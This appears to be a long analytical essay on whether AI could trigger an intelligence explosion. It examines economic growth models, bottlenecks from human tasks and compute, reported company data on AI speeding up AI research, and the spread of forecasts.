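The fastest computer of 2016 did arithmetic more than a hundred billion times as fast as the fastest of 1943, yet economic growth did not speed up. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) explain this in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* using an observation by the economist William Baumol. When one sector improves rapidly, its products get cheaper and its share of spending falls, so the economy comes to depend on whatever is essential but hard to improve. Power stations, for example, have improved only modestly since the Second World War, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much better they can get. If research works the same way, AI could take over most of it and the remaining parts would still limit the overall pace.

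### When machines do nine tenths of the work

How much the faster parts of research matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Below 1, the scarce input limits total output. At 0, inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Aghion and his co-authors treat research as a large set of tasks, such as finding data, solving equations and running experiments. They assume an elasticity below 1, partly because above 1, accumulating machines would make growth explode even without further automation.

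Suppose a laboratory's research consists of 100 equally important tasks, with one researcher on each. Machines then take over 90 of the tasks and do unlimited amounts of them. The 100 researchers move to the other ten, ten to each task.

If the tasks can't substitute for one another, output depends on the task with the least effort. Each task that isn't automated used to have one researcher and now has ten, so output rises tenfold. At an elasticity of 0.5, output is 1 divided by the average of 1/effort over all the tasks. Before automation, this average is 1. Afterwards, the 90 automated tasks add nothing to the sum and the other ten add 1/10 each, so the sum is 1 and the average over 100 tasks is 1/100. Output therefore rises 100-fold.

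Under Tadepalli's general formula, research output can rise to at most (1/h)^(1/(1−σ)) times what people alone would achieve, where h is the share of tasks people still do and σ is the elasticity.

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 134,000 |

Much of the gain comes from reassigning the 90 displaced researchers to the remaining tasks. If they had left instead, with one person still on each remaining task, output would have risen tenfold at an elasticity of 0.5 and not at all at 0. Real laboratories would fall somewhere between full reassignment and none, because a good programmer may be a poor judge of which experiment to run.

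The table also measures research effort, not progress. With enough duplicated work, a hundredfold rise in effort might make progress only ten times as fast, and even that speedup fades as ideas get harder to find. In the model of Aghion and his co-authors, a single round of automation raises the level of technology but normally leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged. So 90% automation can't sustain an explosion by itself, though it could bring a very large burst of progress.

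### When automation continues

Automation need not stop at 90%. Suppose that every year machines take over a tenth of the tasks that people still do. The ceiling on research output then rises by 11% a year at an elasticity of 0, and by 23% a year at 0.5, because the same number of researchers concentrate on fewer tasks. Automating the first 90% of tasks takes about 22 years and reaching 99% takes another 22, and each period raises the ceiling by the same factor.

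Aghion and colleagues, including Charles Jones, show that this produces steady exponential growth. Automation sustains this growth, as a growing population of researchers does in Jones's equation. Growth accelerates only if machines take over a rising fraction of the remaining tasks each year, which could happen if better technology speeds up automation.

At an elasticity of exactly 1, no task is a strict bottleneck, and growth can become infinite at a finite date with only half of all tasks automated, if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If machines take over every task, people no longer limit the pace, and the outcome depends on whether r is above 1.

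Full automation may still leave an input that nobody can improve much, such as energy. Incentives may also create a bottleneck. If each innovation needs a human step but the next innovation replaces it almost immediately, companies earn too little to pay for that step, and innovation stops.

### Weak links in the economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use American data to estimate how much such "weak links" limit output. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3 and first consider an extreme case in which AI could do some tasks infinitely well tomorrow. Software accounts for about 2% of the economy, and unlimited software would raise total output by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less at 0.3. The cognitive work that people now do accounts for about a third of the economy by cost, and an unlimited supply of it would raise output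 by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3.

That last figure seems surprisingly small partly because the calculation assumes the displaced workers do no other work. If they could all move to the remaining human tasks and do them as well as the people already there, the same formula would give a gain of nearly 50%. Retraining half the workforce would take time, but the difference shows how much these results depend on whether workers can switch tasks.

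Software firms already seem to face a similar bottleneck. MIT Sloan's article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. A release also needs people to decide what to build, review the code and test the product. With an elasticity of 0.5, and effort on everything else unchanged, the figures for coding and releases would fit a business where coding is a little over a third of the cost of a release. Other combinations of elasticity and cost share would also fit, and coding activity is a poor measure of useful code. The firms may release more once they have reorganised their other work.

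Jones and Tonetti find that, historically, machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. They calculate that if automation had stopped in 1950, with machines still improving at the tasks they already did, private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Most of the benefit came from giving machines more tasks, since improving machines on a fixed set of tasks soon stopped helping. To estimate when tasks were automated, they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken them over at various dates. They call this measurement "heroic", and if the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the lower bound on the machines' advantage in private business drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

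They then let automation speed up the discovery of new ideas, which in turn speeds up automation. The results, from a version of March 2026 marked as preliminary, depend heavily on how fast machines improve:

- **As in private business since 1950.** Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at a constant growth rate.
- **As in the computer industry.** Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% in 2040. Incomes become infinite around 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

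Growth explodes only if their measure of the feedback is above 1, and it is 0.95 in the first case and 2.06 in the second. With the second value, a simple hyperbola with the same initial growth would reach infinity in about 23 years, while their full model takes about 40. They attribute the delay to the weak links, which hold growth back until machines have taken over nearly all of them. With the first value, growth eventually levels off at a high rate, but 0.95 is so close to the threshold that a small error in the inputs could mean an explosion instead, though still a distant one.

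In the slower case, growth also accelerates in almost the same way for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or leave 3% to people forever. The two paths differ noticeably only once the economy gets close to automating the last tasks, so an observer in 2090 still could not tell from the growth figures whether a permanent bottleneck lay ahead.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks economists forecast much less growth than AI executives largely because they consider weak links a serious constraint. The dispute is partly about timing. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that people must still decide which hypothesis a computer should test, and that growth won't speed up much until machines do the vast majority of such tasks. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects this to happen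 sooner than Jones does, and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The post gives 13% for Jones's fastest scenario, compared with just under 10% in the March version of his paper, so Jones may have raised his estimate.

### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in economic statistics. In a draft of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017), he argued that the outcome depends on how well information can replace "stuff" such as labour, energy and materials. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1, production shifts towards the fast-improving input and growth accelerates. In one of his simulations, described in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, the elasticity is 1.25 and technology makes capital 10% more productive each year. Growth keeps rising even though the rate of innovation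 stays constant, and capital's share of income slowly rises.

One test is whether consumers spend a growing share of their money on whatever is getting cheaper fastest, as they would if demand were elastic. Nordhaus examined 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012 and found that spending tended to grow faster where prices rose faster. Computing became vastly cheaper but did not come to dominate consumers' budgets.

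Nordhaus also looked for signs in production that a singularity was approaching. If it were, productivity growth should be accelerating and capital's share of income should be heading towards 100%, but productivity growth was slowing. According to Overcoming Bias, the best estimates had the wrong sign for four of the working paper's six predictions. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a link post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets this as not before 2100.

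Nordhaus (2021) published the final version in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* nearly two years before the release of ChatGPT, so his tests don't cover anything AI has done since. Jones and Tonetti's data partly update one of those tests. In their data, capital's share of income in American private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. This is the direction Nordhaus associated with a singularity, but the share is still far from 100%, and ordinary automation could also have raised it.

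The capital-share test also covers only one route to explosive growth. Nordhaus held that unbounded growth requires an elasticity above 1 in production, in which case capital must eventually take nearly all income. A stable capital share would rule out that route. But in Jones and Tonetti's model, the elasticity is far below 1, and growth can still explode if machines keep taking over tasks, even when capital's share settles at around 36%. Nordhaus's finding that productivity growth was slowing is harder to dismiss, although it shows only that no acceleration had begun.

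### Experiments need computing power

The computing power needed to test ideas is the most obvious candidate for the slowest part of AI research. Even if AI supplies unlimited researchers, they may have to wait for the same chips. Whitfill and Wu ask whether better thinking could replace some experiments, for example through more careful designs or tests on smaller systems.

Whitfill and Wu derive what an explosion would require when the stock of chips is fixed and AI can do everything a human researcher does. If the elasticity between researchers and computing power is above 1, r only has to exceed 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by researchers' share of the research budget, which is 2 if half the budget goes to computing. If the elasticity is below 1, the fixed supply of computing caps useful research effort, so an explosion would require ideas to get easier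 to find. Whitfill and Wu doubt that they do, because even a fixed human staff could then produce an explosion without AI.

To estimate the elasticity, they collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared the price of renting chips with researchers' pay, and computing power with headcount. A company that wants the most research for its money will use more computing per researcher as computing gets cheaper relative to pay. The elasticity is the percentage by which computing per researcher rises when the relative price of computing falls by 1%.

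Whitfill and Wu's first specification treats every unit of computing power alike and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that researchers can readily replace computing power. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the most advanced systems, so each experiment takes more computing power as those systems grow. It gives an estimate of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

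Both results come from the same shift in spending from staff towards computing. Computing was getting much cheaper relative to staff when priced per calculation, so companies seem to have bought more of it in place of staff. But if it is priced per large experiment, computing was getting more expensive relative to staff, and companies still spent more on it, which suggests they could not do without it.

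The data can't show which reading is right. The companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so both estimates are based on the assumption that it was always a third of what they used for training, a figure taken from a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance. The second specification holds training computing constant, so research computing is constant too, and only the number of staff can vary. An estimate near 0 then means that staffing did not respond to relative prices, which is weak evidence about whether clever researchers could manage with fewer experiments. The first estimate also has a problem, because companies were scaling up their training runs for reasons that had little to do with the price of researchers.

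The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of the price of computing. By the paper's own condition, 0.89 rules out an explosion unless ideas get easier to find. But an elasticity just below 1 would do little to constrain research for a long time. If experiments account for half of research costs, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that unlimited researchers could raise research effort about 300-fold at an elasticity of 0.89 before the shortage of computing stopped further gains. At 0.5, they could only double it. If the elasticity is below 1, acceleration can't go on forever, but the boom before it ends is larger the closer the elasticity is to 1.

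### Two conditions at once

Tadepalli combines the task model with the feedback loop. He objects to the usual assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his model, extra copies of an AI help only with tasks that AI can do.

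AI therefore has to improve in both *capability*, the share of research tasks it can do, and *efficiency*, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Whichever improves more slowly limits the pace of research. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster, but research still has to wait for people to do the rest. If AI becomes able to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same computing power more thinly across them.

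Each has its own version of r, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the rate at which AI gets more efficient by the rate at which research staff grows. The central figures are continuous growth rates of 92% and 86% a year, which give the estimate of 1.07 mentioned earlier.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so he estimates capability indirectly:

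1. METR's time horizon for AI systems doubled every 131 days from 2023 onwards.
2. Earlier research attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power, which his model holds fixed.
3. Among METR's own test tasks, the hours of work thin out as tasks get longer, at a rate which implies that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work.

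With an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, these steps give capability returns of 3.45, so each doubling of cumulative research effort raises the ceiling set by the human tasks about 11-fold. Even at an elasticity of 0, the least favourable case, the same figures would give returns of about 1.35. So if machines kept taking over tasks at this pace, the tasks left to humans would not stop the explosion.

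Tadepalli varied all the inputs within the range of published evidence in 200,000 simulations.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Slow efficiency growth alone prevented an explosion in 37% of the simulations, and slow capability growth alone prevented one in 7%. In another 7%, both were too slow. He warns that the 49% of simulations that ended in an explosion should not be read as the probability of one, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose and the data are too noisy to support a precise estimate.

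Most of the disagreement comes from estimates of how fast AI gets more efficient. One of his four sources puts the improvement at about 9% a year, excluding gains that depend on scale, while another finds that the computing power needed for a given score on science questions falls more than threefold a year. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth explodes, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth do. Lowering the central value for efficiency returns by about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model.

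Capability looks safer, but the evidence for it is limited. The estimate of how work thins out rests on 15 tasks longer than four hours, none of which took people more than 18.5 hours. The model works only if the same pattern holds for projects that take months or years. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which real research often lacks. If AI gets stuck on the messier parts, such as deciding what is worth studying, a longer time horizon would overstate how much human work AI can replace.

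The model's most serious omission, which Tadepalli points out himself, is that it includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the experiments they need to do or the training of their successors. A limit on either could prevent an explosion in simulations where both of his conditions hold. The model also leaves out the possibility of AI becoming better than any person at choosing research directions, which could make an explosion more likely. Because it always leaves some tasks to people, it can't describe what would happen after full automation.

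How much a limit on experiments would slow research depends on how well findings from small systems carry over to large ones. In Whitfill and Wu's second specification, a laboratory that can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth of full size can run a thousand times as many. If that advantage stays fixed, it speeds up research but doesn't remove the limit. To remove it, AI researchers would have to learn what they need from ever smaller experiments.

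## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Outsiders have had to estimate the strength of the feedback loop from public data because the companies kept most of the relevant figures private. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish some of them. AI now clearly does a large part of the work of building AI, but how much this speeds up research is much harder to determine.

### What the companies report

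According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's AI system, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into its codebase in May 2026. Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines ignores quality.

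Writing code is only part of research, so in September 2026 Anthropic published an index meant to cover all of it. Its scale, from the research organisation Epoch AI, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

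According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and sorting them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so the index relies on Claude models to assess Claude's own role. The steepness of the rise also depends on where the line between "collaborates" and "leads" falls. If much of the work was just below that line in February, a modest improvement could have moved a lot of it across at once.

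OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". Chan and colleagues summarise the claim as meaning that OpenAI's systems routinely complete research tasks that would take staff days. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes a July figure from OpenAI that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This is strong evidence that OpenAI finds such work worth paying for, but it doesn't show how much research the company got for the money, and a share that starts near zero can easily grow 100-fold.

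### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

Suppose a project takes 100 days of staff time, and Claude takes over 26 of them without needing any human attention. The project now takes 74 days, so research goes 1.35 times as fast. The true speed-up would be smaller because a person still has to write the instruction and supervise at the "leads" level, but it would also be larger because AI helps with most of the remaining work. The 26% figure is therefore compatible with either almost no speed-up or a large one.

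AI also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic would not have assigned anyone to the job for that long, so the fixes did not bring any research forward by four years, though they were useful and raised Claude's share of the code.

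Anthropic found that human code review had become a bottleneck, and its October 2026 study of its own workplace found that people struggled to keep up with AI's output in other work too. By August, employees' agents were working six times as many hours as the employees. However, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring. According to the Russian news report *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), reading everything Claude produced in these sessions could take more than half the working week in some teams, and hours of agent activity are not proof of useful work.

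These are the weak links in the economists' models, and they seem to have appeared well before full automation. Companies can remove some of them, for instance by having AI review the code, as Anthropic already does. Others, such as deciding which experiments should get computing power, may be harder to hand over to AI.

### Estimates of the speed-up

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated that with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best system at the time, they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have pursued anyway, so the estimate excludes extra work that AI made possible. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

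Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a much lower guess, that AI sped up the staff's work by about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. Its author has low confidence in these numbers but thinks well-informed Anthropic employees would also choose a number closer to 1.5 than 4.

Even a real fourfold gain in staff output would speed up research less than fourfold, because research also uses computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading AI systems. If the elasticity of substitution between staff and computing is 1, a fourfold increase in staff output raises total research effort by the cube root of four, or about 1.6 times. Redwood Research's figure of 1.55 would raise it by only 16%. With a lower elasticity, the gains would be smaller.

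Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI, according to the system card, or safety report, that it released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR had access to information on training and computing power, interviews with staff, and results from systems Anthropic had not yet released. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that growth in computing power did not explain the change and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

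The two findings are closer than they look. If the old pace is 1, the acceleration adds 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that is 0.72. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level, just short of a doubling.

METR's estimate is the best so far, because an outside organisation made it with access that outsiders rarely get. But the public has to take much of it on trust, because Anthropic could censor confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for supporting the conclusions. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the general improvement. If progress was unusually slow in the earlier period, the later period would look fast by comparison. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 allows for more of these doubts.

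This result is in some tension with the modest estimates of how much AI helps staff. If salaries are a third of costs and the elasticity is 1, AI would have to make staff about five times as productive to speed up research 1.7 times. Redwood Research's guess was far lower, although it was for an earlier system. In informal Slack polls in October, some Anthropic employees estimated that AI sped them up as much as twelvefold, but people who answer such polls are not a random sample. Perhaps AI had become several times more helpful in half a year. It may also directly reduce the computing power that experiments need, or METR's estimate may be too high.

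### What AI can do without direction

METR found that Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. The feedback loop would be much stronger if AI could do research by itself, and the evidence on whether it can varies greatly with the kind of task.

AI does best when someone else has set the goal and a computer can check the answer. Anthropic tests each new Claude system by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The size of these gains depends on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups in real training, but the improvement between systems on the same code is still impressive.

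In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI system can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong system's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale systems.

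Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic's researchers took 129 moments in real work sessions where a colleague had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then picked the better of Claude's choice and the human's. Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best system of November 2025. But the human had gone wrong in all of these cases. In another 127 cases, where the human's next move was strong, the AI systems won only about 20% of the time. The results show that Claude's judgement is improving, but not that it is better than the researchers'.

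Outside checks are less encouraging. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind two unpublished studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting studies. Two cases don't establish a general rule, and reviewers' standards differ, but these reviewers had studied the same questions themselves. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), saw no upward trend in OpenAI's results on real research tasks. If he is right, progress on neatly defined tests has been much faster than progress in research itself.

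### Is AI progress itself accelerating?

If AI were greatly speeding up AI research, AI systems should be improving faster than before. The two best-known measures of AI progress both show a speedup, but its timing does not fit very well with AI having caused it.

METR defines an AI system's time horizon as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes successfully 50% of the time. Horizons used to double about every seven months, growing about 3.3-fold a year, and now double about every four months, growing about eightfold a year.

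The speed-up does not seem to have continued. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached 90 minutes a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. The horizon doubled every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second. Three systems are too few to establish a slowdown, but they show no sign of the shrinking doubling times that a strengthening feedback loop would produce.

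The time horizon also can't show what has happened since. METR found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours, which is at the upper end of what METR's tasks can measure. Beyond that point, a system could improve a little or a lot and get much the same result.

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so harder tests can take over as older ones become too easy. It included 37 when Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* discussed it. Epoch dates a faster trend to early 2024, and the index has since risen steadily by about 15 points a year. When that trend began, a year before Claude Code, AI wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code, so it could hardly have been the main cause of the acceleration.

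Money and computing power are more likely causes. Todd also thinks that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to accelerate progress much. A rough calculation from the figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect supports this view. Across AI systems, a tenfold increase in training compute is associated with a gain of about 15 points on Epoch's index. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third of the previous year's level. Together these are equivalent to multiplying compute by 12 to 15 each year, which corresponds to a gain of 16 to 18 points on the index. Ordinary growth in chips and progress in algorithms are therefore enough to explain the trend without any contribution from AI.

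A steady rate of AI progress doesn't prove that AI added nothing. Few companies have published their training compute since 2024, and if that compute has grown more slowly than before, AI-assisted research may have made up the difference.

Anthropic's own version of the index, which uses internal as well as public benchmarks, is evidence against steady progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that the company's systems followed a straight line until Mythos Preview, which scored well above it. METR's later study found that the faster pace had lasted a year, which suggests that the result was not just a lucky jump. Anthropic's index may differ from Epoch's because it uses different benchmarks or because it covers one company rather than the whole field. A company that is catching up with its rivals can improve faster than the best systems across the field.

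More money can also produce a feedback loop. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and staff, which produce better AI. This loop is slower than the software loop because it requires building chips and data centres. For now, most of the money comes from investors who expect later profits. Staff numbers at the leading companies have been growing two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Progress driven by such growth can be very fast, but it will slow when growth in staff and chips slows. Local opposition alone led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

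### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep getting faster if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call such an acceleration self-sustaining.

The core of their model is a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. Its strength is the product of three numbers:

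return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms

The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. The first number is the r of the earlier models, which is about 1 here because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. The third number comes from Epoch's index, which rises about 6.5 points each time computing power grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and rests on the assumption that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power.

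There is hardly any direct evidence for the second number, so the paper calculates how large it would have to be. It would have to be 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the loop would be strong enough if replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

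One estimate of how far AI is from this threshold comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Early in 2025 there was no convincing evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If it now makes them four times as productive, as in Anthropic's poll, the gain averages about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. On this estimate the feedback is real but not self-sustaining, because reaching the threshold would have required productivity to rise roughly tenfold over those 16 points.

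The 9% is probably too high as an average, because the poll overstates the gain and staff time is only one input to research. Redwood Research's guess of 1.55 would bring it below 3%. But an average wouldn't show whether the return had risen recently. If AI had hardly helped over the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight, the recent return would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

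The threshold is just as uncertain. The paper lists several estimates of how quickly algorithms improve, and the table shows what each would imply if research effort still triples every year and nothing else in the calculation changes.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small systems) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (largest systems) | 0.83 | 18% |
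| 3-fold (the authors' choice) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a return of 9% a point would be enough. But OpenAI has rapidly increased the computing power it uses for coding agents, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again. The authors call their calculation "back-of-the-envelope", and its conclusion could change if any of several inputs took a different plausible value. Tadepalli's simulations are about as inconclusive, with an explosion in 49% of cases.

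Even a loop above the threshold might produce only a short burst of progress. If AI can improve only one of two processes that each use half the computing power for training, it can at most halve the total. Some improvements are also limited. If the code that runs on a chip already achieves 50% of the possible speed, nobody can do more than double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with algorithms that take few resources to test and least with fundamental changes in design, so early gains could be fast and then stall.

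AI might become very good at improving algorithms, and at other work that a computer can check, while making little progress on tasks that require taste or long experience. Those narrow skills are enough to sustain the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. An index built from easily checked tasks could then rise faster and faster while AI's usefulness on other tasks grew at its old pace.

To narrow the uncertainty, some researchers have asked companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI. A randomised trial that gave some research teams a more capable AI system than others would be even better. Without one, a company can't easily separate the effect of its AI from the effect of staff and chips it added at the same time.

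### The spread of forecasts

Forecasts differ far more than the measurements do. In April 2026, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their estimates for an "automated coder" about a year and a half earlier. They define this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new data from METR. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

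Other forecasters expect a much slower pace. In August 2025 METR published a small study in which experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of prediction) estimated the chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple in speed by 2029. The median expert put it at 20% and the median superforecaster at 8%. In a June 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century. The institute's standard was demanding, since the AI had to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

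The earlier dates follow almost directly from METR's trend. A three-month project takes a person about 500 working hours. Starting from twelve hours in March 2026, the time horizon would have to double 5.4 times to reach that length. If it doubles every four months, it would get there around the beginning of 2028, and at the older pace of seven months, in the spring of 2029. For this to take until 2050, the doubling time would have to lengthen to more than four years.

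The pace of the trend therefore can't explain a two-decade difference between forecasts, and the different milestones explain only part of it. The main disagreement is over whether success on METR's tasks, which have clear goals and automatic scoring, will carry over to work that has neither. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists this among the four biggest unresolved questions in such forecasts. People who expect automated research by 2028 assume that the gap in performance between the two kinds of work will close as time horizons lengthen, as it has for much of software engineering. Those who expect it decades later think that a system could pass every test with clear goals and automatic scoring and still be unable to identify worthwhile research questions.

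## Whether faster AI research would speed up the rest of science

An intelligence explosion could make AI research extremely fast and still leave most other science near its present pace. AI researchers can test their ideas on a computer, but biologists have to wait for cells to grow, and astronomers have to wait for new telescopes. The acceleration would spread to other fields only if AI systems could do the thinking in them and if a shortage of thinking limits their progress.

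### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that faster AI research would speed up the rest of science, and that AI will probably bring a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. That period would start when AI systems collectively match human research effort, meaning they can do almost all the thinking that research requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this within two decades. Anyone who doubts that AI will learn to do research with no clear goal or automatic score will reject this premise.

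After that, the argument depends on growth rates. Human research effort grows by at most 4% a year, while MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the number of AI researchers could grow 25-fold a year. More computing power and better algorithms improve training more than tenfold a year, and MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that each tenfold improvement lets an AI system of a given ability run on a tenth of the computing power. The stock of computing power for running AI also grows about 2.5-fold a year, which multiplies the tenfold gain to 25-fold.

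The tenfold figure is the less certain of the two. The price of running a system with a given score on one broad test fell about 500-fold in under three years, which is consistent with it. But research they cite on the trade-off between training and running costs implies that a tenfold gain in training makes systems only about three times cheaper to run, which would reduce the total to eightfold. For the decade after AI matches human effort, they use a range of fivefold to 25-fold a year. The low end assumes no software feedback loop and no growth in training runs.

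They put these rates into Jones's equation with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, both taken from work on the whole American economy. With effort growing 4% a year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year, which compounds to about 3.5-fold in a century.

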